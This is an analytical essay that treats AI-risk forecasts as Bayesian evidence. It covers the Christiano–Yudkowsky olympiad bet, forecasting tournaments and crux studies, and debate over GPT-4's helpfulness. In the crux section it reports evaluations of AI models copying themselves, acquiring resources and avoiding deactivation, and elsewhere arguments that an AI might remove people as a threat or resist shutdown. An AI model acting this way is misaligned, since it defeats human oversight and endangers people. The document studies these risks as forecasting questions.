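These updates also affect his estimate of the danger, though less than they affect his view of takeoff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 40% after a hard takeoff and 15% otherwise. Raising the probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% then increases the total risk from 22.5% to 27.5%. Someone who makes that change has good reason to worry more, because their view of how progress happens has changed.

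Christiano said that a gold would tell him little about the beliefs that most separated him from Yudkowsky. It would not bear much on deep facts about intelligence, because the two were optimistic about similar methods of proving theorems. It would not test his trust in trends, because there was hardly a trend to test. It also would not test his beliefs that progress is continuous in crowded fields and that investors pour money into economically important ones, because theorem proving was neither crowded nor lucrative. He thought that other questions would bear on these beliefs, but he and Yudkowsky had not found one on which they disagreed.

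Christiano did think an AI gold would suggest that his error bars were too narrow in general. Yudkowsky thought the future was hard to predict, whereas Christiano thought people understood it well enough to be justifiably surprised by a gold.

### From two people's numbers to two worldviews

Christiano originally wrote in his post that someone who weighted him and Yudkowsky equally in a mixture of experts should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight if an AI won gold, and Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight if none did. One commenter thought these updates were far too large, since neither man had put much effort into the question, and proposed factors of about 1.05 and 1.005.

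Christiano largely agreed. He replied that the bet compared a few hours of his own thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, but people really wanted to compare the two models of AI progress. He moved the passage to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

A small calculation shows what a factor of 1.05 implies. Let s be the probability that the gap between 8% and 16% really came from the two worldviews. Otherwise it came from something incidental, such as how many old olympiad papers each man had looked at, and both worldviews give gold about 12%. Then

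P(gold | Yudkowsky's worldview) = 0.16s + 0.12(1 − s) = 0.12 + 0.04s

P(gold | Christiano's worldview) = 0.08s + 0.12(1 − s) = 0.12 − 0.04s

If s is 1, the Bayes factor is 2. It falls to 1.4 if s is one half, and to 1.18 if s is a quarter. The commenter's 1.05 requires an s of about 7%, which makes the factor from no gold about 1.006, close to the commenter's other number. So the commenter was in effect treating the gap as almost entirely incidental. That may understate the role of worldviews, since Yudkowsky's readiness to expect sudden breakthroughs in neglected fields comes from his worldview. But Christiano changed his number a good deal after looking up past problems and medal thresholds, without changing his worldview.

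Yudkowsky pointed out in the same discussion that he had named several events he thought more likely under Christiano's view than under his own before the olympiad forecast was made. One was the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth. He also assumed he gave training runs costing a billion dollars a much higher probability than Yudkowsky did. He did not think such a run would refute anyone, and wrote that worldviews do not usually get falsified "so much as modestly undermined".

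### Gold in July 2025

Google and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad. One commenter on Christiano's post thought that the first announcement did not yet meet the terms of the bet but came close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another argued that it did meet them, because Yudkowsky's forecast was that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. A public prediction market on the question rose to 93% and then resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. One reader wrote that by then it was hard to remember which models of AI had produced the disagreement.

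A commenter in 2022 also made a better forecast than Christiano, giving gold a 30% probability based on little more than an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought. The gold favours that forecast over Yudkowsky's by a factor of 0.30 / 0.16, or about 1.9, almost as much as it favours Yudkowsky's over Christiano's. Another commenter believed that most people working on deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. If so, a high probability of gold was common among people who did not share Yudkowsky's expectations about how AI will turn out, so the result is hardly special evidence for those expectations.

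The factor of 2 also covers everything that happened between the forecasts and the gold medal. An AI had reached silver standard in July 2024. Christiano had said in advance that bronze or silver would not change his view, since he thought them much more likely (perhaps 20%) and Yudkowsky had given no number of his own. After the silver, both men would presumably have given gold a much higher probability than in 2022. Anyone who had already updated towards Yudkowsky because of the silver should have updated by less than a factor of 2 when the gold came.

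### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Christiano wanted a larger set of forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute collected one from many more people. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were "superforecasters", generalists with proven records of accurate forecasting. The institute rewarded both groups for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

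By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results. Three are scores on the standard language-model tests MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth is the olympiad gold.

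| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. On average, the experts gave these results a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. The experts were also more pessimistic than the superforecasters about long-run threats, especially AI (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Readers could therefore mistake the table for a test of a worried worldview against an unworried one.

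### Why the four ratios do not multiply

Multiplying the ratios gives

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

or about 6 bits in favour of the experts. Someone who had given the experts' view of AI progress a probability of 10% would end at 88%.

The multiplication is valid only if the four results are independent within each group's view. It would mean that the superforecasters gave the whole set of results a probability of

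0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or three in 100,000. It is hard to believe that many of them held such a view. A superforecaster who learned that AI had done far better than expected on MATH would surely have raised their probability of an olympiad gold. The four results share a pace of progress, as the repeated releases in the earlier invented example did.

An invented model with two paces shows how much this matters. Suppose that each result has a probability of 0.80 if progress is fast and 0.03 if it is slow. The experts give fast progress a weight of 0.28 and the superforecasters give it 0.09. For a single result the marginal likelihoods are

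experts: 0.28 × 0.80 + 0.72 × 0.03 = 0.246

superforecasters: 0.09 × 0.80 + 0.91 × 0.03 = 0.099

These are close to the real averages, and their ratio is 2.5. For all four results together, the slow terms shrink to less than one in a million, which leaves

experts: 0.28 × 0.80⁴ ≈ 0.115

superforecasters: 0.09 × 0.80⁴ ≈ 0.037

The ratio for all four results together is 3.1. Raising the single-result ratio to the fourth power would have given 37. Two results bring the ratio to 3.08, and the other two add almost nothing, because it cannot exceed the ratio of the weights on fast progress, 0.28 / 0.09.

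The real forecasts allow a rough comparison without a model. If gold could come only in a future where the three benchmark results had also come, the probability of all four would equal the probability of gold, and the ratio would be 8.6 / 2.3, or 3.7. If the four results were completely independent, the ratio would be 65. The right figure is probably between the two, and the results' shared causes suggest it is much nearer to 3.7. Developers used similar methods on all four tasks and funded the work from the same boom in AI spending, and both MATH and the olympiad test mathematics.

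The forecasters' errors also look related. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), a review of predictions about MATH and MMLU, reports that an earlier set of forecasters had underestimated progress too, with the true scores falling in the far right tail of their predictions. When people err in the same direction across tests and years, they have probably misjudged the pace of progress once, and each new result reflects that same mistake.

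People can correct this kind of mistake. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined later forecasts of AI scores in 2025. The median forecast was about right on tests of AI research and advanced mathematics, and fairly close on computer use and software engineering, but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. The improvement suggests that people had learned the pace of progress from earlier surprises, but doesn't establish it, because the forecasters and tests were different.

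### Accuracy and long-run risk estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute also scored the tournament's participants on the 38 questions and compared their accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are more credible.

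One explanation is that people who expect catastrophe and people who do not make much the same forecasts for the next three years, so the accuracy of those forecasts cannot favour either side. The other is that near-term forecasts and views about catastrophe are linked, but 38 questions were too few to reveal the link.

If all 169 people were included in the calculation, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation above 0.15 in either direction, so a strong correlation with a well-measured skill would probably have shown up. But a few dozen questions measure skill badly, and a noisy measure weakens every correlation with it. The standard formula multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill rather than luck. If a quarter of the variation reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.3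 would appear as 0.15 and could easily be mistaken for no correlation.

Even 38 overstates how much we could learn from the questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and nearly everyone does well on those. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

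The 38 questions also covered a mix of subjects, and expecting technology to advance quickly would have helped a forecaster on AI but hurt on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The climate experts were not necessarily the people who forecast AI, but an overall accuracy score still averages across these subjects and can hide a link between AI forecasts and AI risk.

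Scoring forecasters only on AI questions would avoid that problem, but those results depend so heavily on the pace of AI progress that they amount to little more than one observation of it. If AI progress had stalled in 2023, the superforecasters would have had the better record on the same four questions. Adding participants, or benchmarks from the same three years, would not change this.

So the near-zero correlation is weak evidence that the two kinds of belief are separate. Karger and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared the forecasts themselves, which does not depend on how events turned out. They found that participants who were strongly concerned about AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not particularly extreme short-range ones. If worried people's near-term forecasts resemble everyone else's, near-term results will do little to distinguish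 the worried from the unworried, however many questions there are. The experts' higher forecasts for AI progress are compatible with this, since experts can forecast more progress on average without the most worried among them standing out.

Karger and colleagues suggest a psychological explanation for the pattern, in which people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely about the distant future, where a wrong forecast is less likely to embarrass them. Composite hypotheses offer another explanation, since a person can reasonably expect three ordinary years followed by an extraordinary century. Both explanations predict that short-range forecasts will be similar, so that finding does not favour either. The psychological explanation accounts better for two other results, which do not follow from the arithmetic of composite hypotheses. Four months of discussion, with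 rewards for good arguments, did not materially change either side's views, and the people most concerned about AI overestimated how high others' long-range risk forecasts would be.

A more direct approach is to look for questions on which worried and sceptical people make different forecasts, as the institute's 2023 study of the two camps did. The tournament has one promising question, which is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote an influential book on the dangers of AI, will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by a Bayes factor of 9. A no would favour the superforecasters by a factor of 0.99 / 0.91, or 0.12 bits, about as much as four olympiads without a gold would have favoured Christiano.

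Those percentages date from 2022, and the answer will again depend largely on the pace of AI progress. In the two-pace model, the four results up to mid-2025 would raise both groups' weight on fast progress above 99.99%, making their forecasts for 2030 almost identical. Real forecasters are less certain, but for anyone who has already updated on the earlier results, a yes in 2030 should still give a further Bayes factor much smaller than 9.

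## A study that searched for near-term tests of AI risk

In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 worried and sceptical forecasters spent eight weeks looking for the kind of question that Christiano and Yudkowsky had struggled to find. They wanted cruxes, meaning events before 2030 that would change their estimates of AI risk by 2100. The best crux they found for bringing the two sides together would, on average, remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair of worried and sceptical forecasters.

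### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who already disagreed about AI risk. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the probability of an AI catastrophe above 10%.

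The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the human population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition would probably exclude an AI takeover that left many people alive, and one participant lowered their probability of catastrophe from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to such takeovers. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found the focus on extinction confusing, because they thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

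The two sides argued on an online forum and in fortnightly video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end each side could describe the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is probably not the main reason they disagree. Their estimates still moved very little. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, partly because of the public response to GPT-4 rather than the debate.

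Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 questions and one-hour forecasts on four.

### Value of information

Call the crux event C and the catastrophe U. Participants gave their probability for C, and their probability for U both now and if C happens. The researchers worked out the remaining number, the probability of U if C does not happen, from the rule that expected changes must average out:

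P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / P(not C)

A crux is useful to someone if it has a reasonable chance of happening and would change their mind. Value of information combines the two. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here between a later credence q and the present credence p:

D(q, p) = q log(q / p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

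In one of the worked examples that Rosenberg and colleagues give, Alice puts catastrophe at 20% and the crux event at 35%. She would go to 28% if it happened and 15.7% if it did not. In bits, the value to her is

0.35 × 0.0265 + 0.65 × 0.0088 ≈ 0.015

The published figures use base-10 logarithms, so they are about 0.3 times as large as the same values in bits. The most she could learn from any question is 0.72 bits, which is what she would learn from being told with certainty whether the catastrophe will happen. She learns about 2% of that from the crux, which is similar to what the concerned group's median member learned from the group's top-ranked cruxes.

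The share of the maximum is the fairer way to compare the two groups. Someone at 25% could learn 0.81 bits from the oracle, but someone at 0.1% could learn only 0.011 bits, because the oracle would almost certainly confirm what they already believe.

### The updates as Bayes factors

The most informative question was worth 5.3% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate these shares with two imaginary forecasters, whose updates can be turned into Bayes factors for catastrophe against no catastrophe.

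| | Concerned | Sceptic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Probability of the crux event | 20% | 20% |
| Catastrophe, if the event happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Bayes factor | 0.20 | 3.5 |
| Catastrophe, if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Bayes factor | 1.27 | 0.41 |

The concerned forecaster starts at odds of 1 to 3. Good news would lower the probability of catastrophe to 6.2%, or odds of 0.066, and 0.066 / 0.333 is 0.20. That news would therefore be five times as likely if no catastrophe is coming. The forecaster expects it not to arrive, and to become slightly more worried as a result. The bad news that would change the sceptic's mind would be 3.5 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming.

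Factors of 5 and 3.5 count as substantial on Jeffreys's scale, but they come from each person's best question out of more than thirty and may be overestimates. Someone who answers that many questions in ten minutes each will give some careless answers, and choosing the question with the largest apparent effect tends to select those answers. Among questions due by 2030, each group's top question was worth only 2.4% of the maximum to the median concerned participant and 1.2% to the median sceptic.

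Each group's top question was whether people like its own members would change their minds. The median concerned participant would drop to 6% if three of five named alignment researchers, Christiano among them, said they had halved their own estimates. Alignment researchers try to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Few sceptics would change their estimates at all in response to the same news. The median sceptic would rise to 1% if the typical superforecaster from the tournament came to put extinction at 5% or more. These are odd cruxes because they don't specify what evidence would change the researchers' or superforecasters' minds.

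### The dangerous-capabilities crux

To find questions that would bring two people together, Rosenberg and colleagues used a measure called value of discrimination. They measure the disagreement between credences a and b by adding the divergence in both directions, D(a, b) + D(b, a), which simplifies to

disagreement = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b)

The value of discrimination is the disagreement now minus the disagreement to expect once the answer is known:

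disagreement now − [c × disagreement if C + (1 − c) × disagreement if not C]

Here c is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C, found by taking the geometric mean of their odds. If the result is positive, they should expect to converge, and if it is negative, to move further apart.

The researchers calculated this for all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. For 49 pairs, the best question due by 2030 was some version of a question about dangerous capabilities. It asks whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks and was then called ARC Evals, or a similar project, will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can do three things:

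- devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help
- acquire the resources they need
- avoid deactivation when operating outside a controlled environment

The models must show these abilities in real conditions or in tests that closely simulate them. The evaluating project sets the standard for what counts as effective, and if projects disagree, a panel decides what most of them believe. The question doesn't require a model to have escaped or done harm, so whether the AI agent break-ins of 2026 satisfy it depends on what evaluators concluded about these abilities.

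Rosenberg and colleagues work through the pair whose share of disagreement removed was the median, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find the capabilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave a yes a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, so the compromise is 22.2%. The formula gives an expected fall of 5.35% in their disagreement, from 22.7 points to 21.48. Averaging the last two gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7 points, a slightly smaller improvement.

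A yes answer would push Blake and Yael further apart. The expected convergence comes from the more likely result, in which evaluators have found nothing of the kind by 2030 and Yael becomes slightly less worried. The median sceptic would react to a yes more strongly than Blake, raising the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, a Bayes factor of about 10, but gave a yes only a 1% chance.

Participants also disagreed about what a yes would mean. One sceptic pointed out that the abilities might barely exist, and that the discovery would lead people to strengthen safeguards. Some concerned participants thought a yes would mean that dangerous AI was nearer, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

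### Why a decisive question is hard to find

The gap between Blake and Yael narrows on average only because they disagree about how likely a yes is. With Yael's own probability, the expected gap is

0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 ≈ 22.7 points

which is exactly where it started.

In general, if two people give the crux event the same probability, each person's expected later credence equals their present credence, so the expected difference between their credences stays the same too. The average size of the gap might grow, if some answer would reverse which of them has the higher credence, but it cannot shrink. The same is true of the logarithmic measure. People can therefore expect to converge only by learning the outcome of an event to which they give different probabilities.

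They must also agree on how the answer should change their forecasts. In a hypothetical example from the report, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would raise their estimate to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and lower it to below 1% if it did not. They disagree about how likely such growth is, with Alice at 1% and Bob at 44%. Learning whether it happens would remove 99% of their disagreement about catastrophe.

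The Forecasting Research Institute argues that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to have such a question, because if one existed they would already disagree less. This is not strictly true, since Alice and Bob's real disagreement is about economic growth, and they could make progress on it today by studying the evidence. The argument is more convincing as an explanation of which disagreements last, because those that survive years of debate tend to be ones that no such question would settle. The study deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly, so the 5% figure may describe firm opponents better than it describes worried and sceptical people in general.

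### Growth and capability milestones

Much of the news that people argue about publicly turned out to matter little. For the median member of each group, six questions had no value of information. These included whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, and whether AI systems would write five published review articles and five top-ten phone apps on their own.

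More than half of each group did not see US growth as relevant to AI risk. Many participants saw no clear connection, and many did not think 4% growth would be very surprising, since the US had grown faster than that in the late 1990s.

Participants disagreed about what much faster economic growth would imply for the risk of catastrophe. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about world growth above 15% in a single year by 2070, ten participants said it would raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said neither. Some thought such growth would prove that people can control very powerful AI, while others thought AI that useful would soon be dangerous. Of the eleven people in the concerned group, six would lower their estimate and five would raise it. The question was still that group's most informative, scoring 8.9% of the maximum for its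 median member. But if the concerned worldview is a mixture of its members' views, their updates partly cancel, and the question is less informative about catastrophe for the mixture than for the members.

Milestones in AI capability were also mostly weak cruxes. The median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12% whether or not an AI could reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030. The median concerned participant would put it at 25% if one could and 16% if none could, but the question had less than half a percent of the maximum value of information for that group's median member. Participants gave few reasons for their ten-minute forecasts. A likely reason is that both groups already expected AI to become very capable, so a milestone in 2030 would mostly be evidence about timing.

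### Agreement on powerful AI, disagreement on what follows

Both groups thought that powerful AI would very probably arrive by 2100. The study defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median probability was 88% in the concerned group and 90% in the sceptical group, so its arrival by 2100 would give a Bayes factor of 0.88 / 0.90, or 0.98. That is almost no evidence about which group was right, although the date of arrival might provide some.

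Dividing each group's final probability of catastrophe by its probability of powerful AI gives a rough estimate of the risk if powerful AI arrives, which is 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. Nearly all of the disagreement is therefore about what happens after powerful AI arrives. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

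Some sceptics expected that many important tasks would still need people and that robotics would progress slowly. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with 4% from the concerned group. The median probability that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.02% among sceptics and 12% among the concerned group. Sceptics argued that an AI could have a vast range of goals and that few of them require killing everyone. Concerned participants replied that an AI with almost any ambitious goal would have reason to take resources from people and remove them as a threat.

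The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. The concerned group gave 40%. The concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, whereas the sceptics put most of it after 2200. An AI release in the 2020s can provide little evidence about a disagreement over timing on that scale.

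### Bayes factors between the groups

Value of information measures how much a person learns about catastrophe from an event. An onlooker unsure which group to believe can also compare the groups by dividing the concerned group's probability of the event by the sceptics'. The table shows this ratio of medians for some of the questions due by 2030.

| Event | Concerned | Sceptics | Factor if yes | Factor if no |
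| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators find dangerous capabilities | 25% | 1% | 25 | 0.76 |
| US requires AI testing before deployment | 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.22 |
| AI writes review articles and top-ten apps | 20% | 5% | 4 | 0.84 |
| US growth averages at least 4% | 25% | 10% | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| AI writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | 0.93 | 1.17 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 1.13 |

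The sceptics thought both achievements in the last two rows were more likely than the concerned group did, so an impressive release does not always support the concerned group's view.

The dangerous-capabilities question looks like a far better test than the olympiad. Its expected yield is 0.86 bits if the concerned group's median is right and 0.35 bits if the sceptics' is right, compared with about 0.05 bits for the olympiad. An onlooker who trusted the groups equally would start with a 12% estimate of catastrophe, then raise it to about 24% after a yes or lower it to about 10% after a no.

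However, the factor of 25 is probably too high. A composite hypothesis's prediction is the average of its members' predictions, not the median, and a median of 1% doesn't show the effect of people such as Blake, who gave 15%. If Blake were the only exception and the other ten sceptics all said 1%, their average would be 2.3% and the factor would fall to 11. The concerned group's number is also unstable. Its median was 40% when participants spent ten minutes on a slightly different version of the question, and 25% when they spent an hour.

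The row on US testing rules shows another danger. A yes would favour the concerned group by a factor of 8 and a no would favour the sceptics by a factor of 4.5, so on average this question separates the groups better than any other in the table. Yet the median member of each group said the answer would not change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe at all. The same method would make the onlooker much more worried because the US government had started to require tests. That makes sense only if skill at predicting American regulation carries over to predicting catastrophe, and the tournament's accuracy scores gave little sign of that kind of carry-over. The factor for dangerous capabilities is easier to take seriously because whether AI will resist human control is part of what the groups disagree about.

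### How far the 5% can be trusted

With only 11 people in each group, recruiting a few different people could have changed the results. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the original groups, so that some people appeared more than once and others not at all. The concerned group's top few questions stayed near the top, but much of the order below them was noise, as was most of the sceptics' ranking.

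Individual answers were also unreliable. One question asked about two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant gave a 37% chance of catastrophe if such disasters occurred. After an hour, the median was 17%, which was lower than the median estimate if no such disasters occurred. Concerned participants also said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several lowered their estimates during the study because governments and the public were paying attention.

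People may also have imagined different events when they answered the same question. If the question was about an AI that resists shutdown, a worried person may have pictured one that defies a government, while a sceptic pictured a minor lab result that technically meets the criteria. If so, their stated updates exaggerate how differently they would react to the same real event.

The 5% applies to a single question, but dozens of the questions will have answers by the end of 2030. The most important gap in the study is that the researchers did not ask how those answers were correlated, so we can't tell how much they would change people's minds together. Suppose the concerned forecaster at 25% is hoping for three good events, each with the factors from the earlier table (0.20 if it happens and 1.27 if it doesn't), and none of them happens. If the events are independent, both when a catastrophe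 is coming and when it is not, the combined factor is 1.27³, or about 2, and the estimate rises to about 41%. If all three depend on a single breakthrough, it rises only to 29.7%. The study therefore supports the claim that no single question it tried would settle much, but it is weaker evidence that the whole record up to 2030 will settle little.

### Questions from conditional trees

*Conditional Trees* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to find good questions more systematically. The institute asked experts to draw simplified Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events before it. Interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023 produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100.

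The Forecasting Research Institute found that the average question due in 2030 was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Careful interviews seem to produce better questions than choosing by popularity does. But if a popular question is worth 0.1% of the maximum, one nine times as informative is still worth only 0.9%. The result also comes from eight superforecasters, so it doesn't show what would change the views of people who are already worried.

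The study also compared its questions with popular ones, not with the cruxes from the 2023 study. Rosenberg and colleagues had considered ideas from the conditional-trees interviews when they chose those cruxes, and the best shared crux still removed only about 5% of the disagreement. Forecasters can now publicly answer some of the conditional-trees questions in *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of ten on the forecasting site Metaculus that is due to run until 2100.

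## Whether GPT-4's helpfulness counts against AI risk

GPT-4 usually did what its users meant. In 2023 some people argued that this was evidence against the older case for expecting an AI catastrophe, and others replied that the older case had never predicted otherwise. They disagreed partly about how much weight early misbehaviour by AI had in the worried worldview. Across the plausible values of that weight, GPT-4's good behaviour ranges from fairly substantial evidence for optimism to slight evidence for worry.

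### What the older warnings predicted

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, compared GPT-4 with earlier warnings from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky works. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, someone asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building, and the genie harms her while moving her out because the wish did not mention her safety. In a 2017 talk, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares used the example of the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

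GPT-4 generally follows the intention behind an instruction, unlike the genie or the broom, and it gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett concluded that MIRI's researchers should probably think alignment is easier than they used to.

Barnett says that MIRI expected difficulty with "value identification", which means producing something people can consult to learn how good or bad any outcome is. He thinks that asking GPT-4 comes close to this, and that its judgement is roughly that of an ordinary person. Value identification differs from understanding human values, because an AI could understand them perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent. Barnett does not claim that MIRI expected AI to be incapable of understanding human values, or that GPT-4 cares about them.

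According to Barnett's summary, which he calls a caricature, MIRI replied that making an AI care had always been the hard part. Soares had written that most of the problem was pointing a powerful mind at any goal at all, and that choosing the goal was a much smaller part.

The old texts partly support both sides. In its 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, MIRI warns that a system clever enough to work out what people intend will not necessarily pursue it. This warning supports MIRI's account. In the same passage, MIRI calls it implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's full intentions for a machine "even for simple tasks", which supports Barnett's account. But MIRI then proposes that machines learn values from data, as they learn to recognise cats in pictures. GPT-4 also learned from data, so its success is poor evidence against that passage. Barnett accepts that the complexity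 of human values mainly rules out very naive methods, such as writing the values by hand.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it matched people in general scientific ability. Barnett suspects they were pessimistic about value identification largely because they thought language understanding would arrive too late to help. As one reviewer of the essay pointed out, many people had already updated on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, so GPT-4 should have changed their views less.

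A year later Barnett stood by the argument but regretted the wording, which many readers had misunderstood. He restated it as a claim about behaviour, writing that people on LessWrong around 2015 commonly expected an AI to pursue a slightly wrong goal rigidly and to extremes, whereas language models usually do what the user had in mind.

### The reply that failures come later

The argument continued in December 2023 in a LessWrong discussion, *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, complained that many standard ideas about alignment make no testable predictions until AI has started to become enormously powerful. He thought one idea did make a prediction. If specifying human goals is laborious and fragile, getting GPT-4 to help people should have been extremely hard, though he granted that this did not follow with certainty.

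Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that he expected AI to look great until it "explodes". He compared it to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that seemed to thrive until its sudden collapse in 2022. (Whether a theory of catastrophe may decline to predict early systems at all is a separate dispute. Habryka did predict something, which was that they would look good.)

Another participant expected training on human feedback to break down in opaque systems that are both highly agentic (they pursue goals over many steps on their own) and highly situationally aware (they understand that they are AI systems and how people train and test them). GPT-4 was opaque, but it was not very agentic and had perhaps a medium amount of situational awareness. The participant also did not expect the failures to look like the genie's, because a capable system would not make such stupid mistakes. They claimed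 that they would have predicted GPT-4's behaviour correctly if someone had told them in 2019 how OpenAI would train it, so they saw little reason to update.

One contributor to the thread had found it less predictable. They said that in 2019 it had seemed plausible that good behaviour at GPT-4's level would require much more elaborate methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Simple feedback training with a careful supervisor turned out to be enough. They also argued that the point at which this training fails matters a great deal, even if everyone agrees that it will fail eventually. If it keeps working up to human-level AI, people could use those systems to help align slightly smarter ones.

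There is some evidence that people worried about AI risk already expected late failures before they saw GPT-4. The thread quotes an earlier warning that methods for stopping robots from breaking vases might work for housecleaning robots but fail for superintelligent AI. Another contributor remembered people close to MIRI complaining that this kind of work missed the hard part of the problem. A third asked why, in that case, almost nobody had said beforehand that the genie's mistakes would be trivial to avoid in systems at or below human level.

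Calling a problem unimportant is different from calling it easy. Someone can dismiss research on robots breaking vases without saying how often they expect it to happen. The old texts therefore show that people worried about AI risk gave some weight to late failure, but not how much.

### The Bayes factor for different weights

An invented example shows how much the missing number matters. Let the worried worldview have two sub-hypotheses:

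- Failures show early, so that even systems like GPT-4 are hard to make helpful. This gives GPT-4's helpfulness a probability of 0.2.
- Failures show only late, in agentic and situationally aware systems. This gives it a probability of 0.9.

Let a be the weight on early failure. The marginal likelihood of helpfulness under the worried worldview is

0.2a + 0.9(1 − a) = 0.9 − 0.7a

If the optimistic worldview gives helpfulness a probability of 0.9, the Bayes factor for optimism is 0.9 / (0.9 − 0.7a). The last column of the table changes the optimists' probability from 0.9 to 0.70.

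| Weight on early failure (a) | Probability of helpfulness if worried | Factor for optimism at 0.90 | Factor for optimism at 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.64 | 1.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 3.33 | 2.59 |

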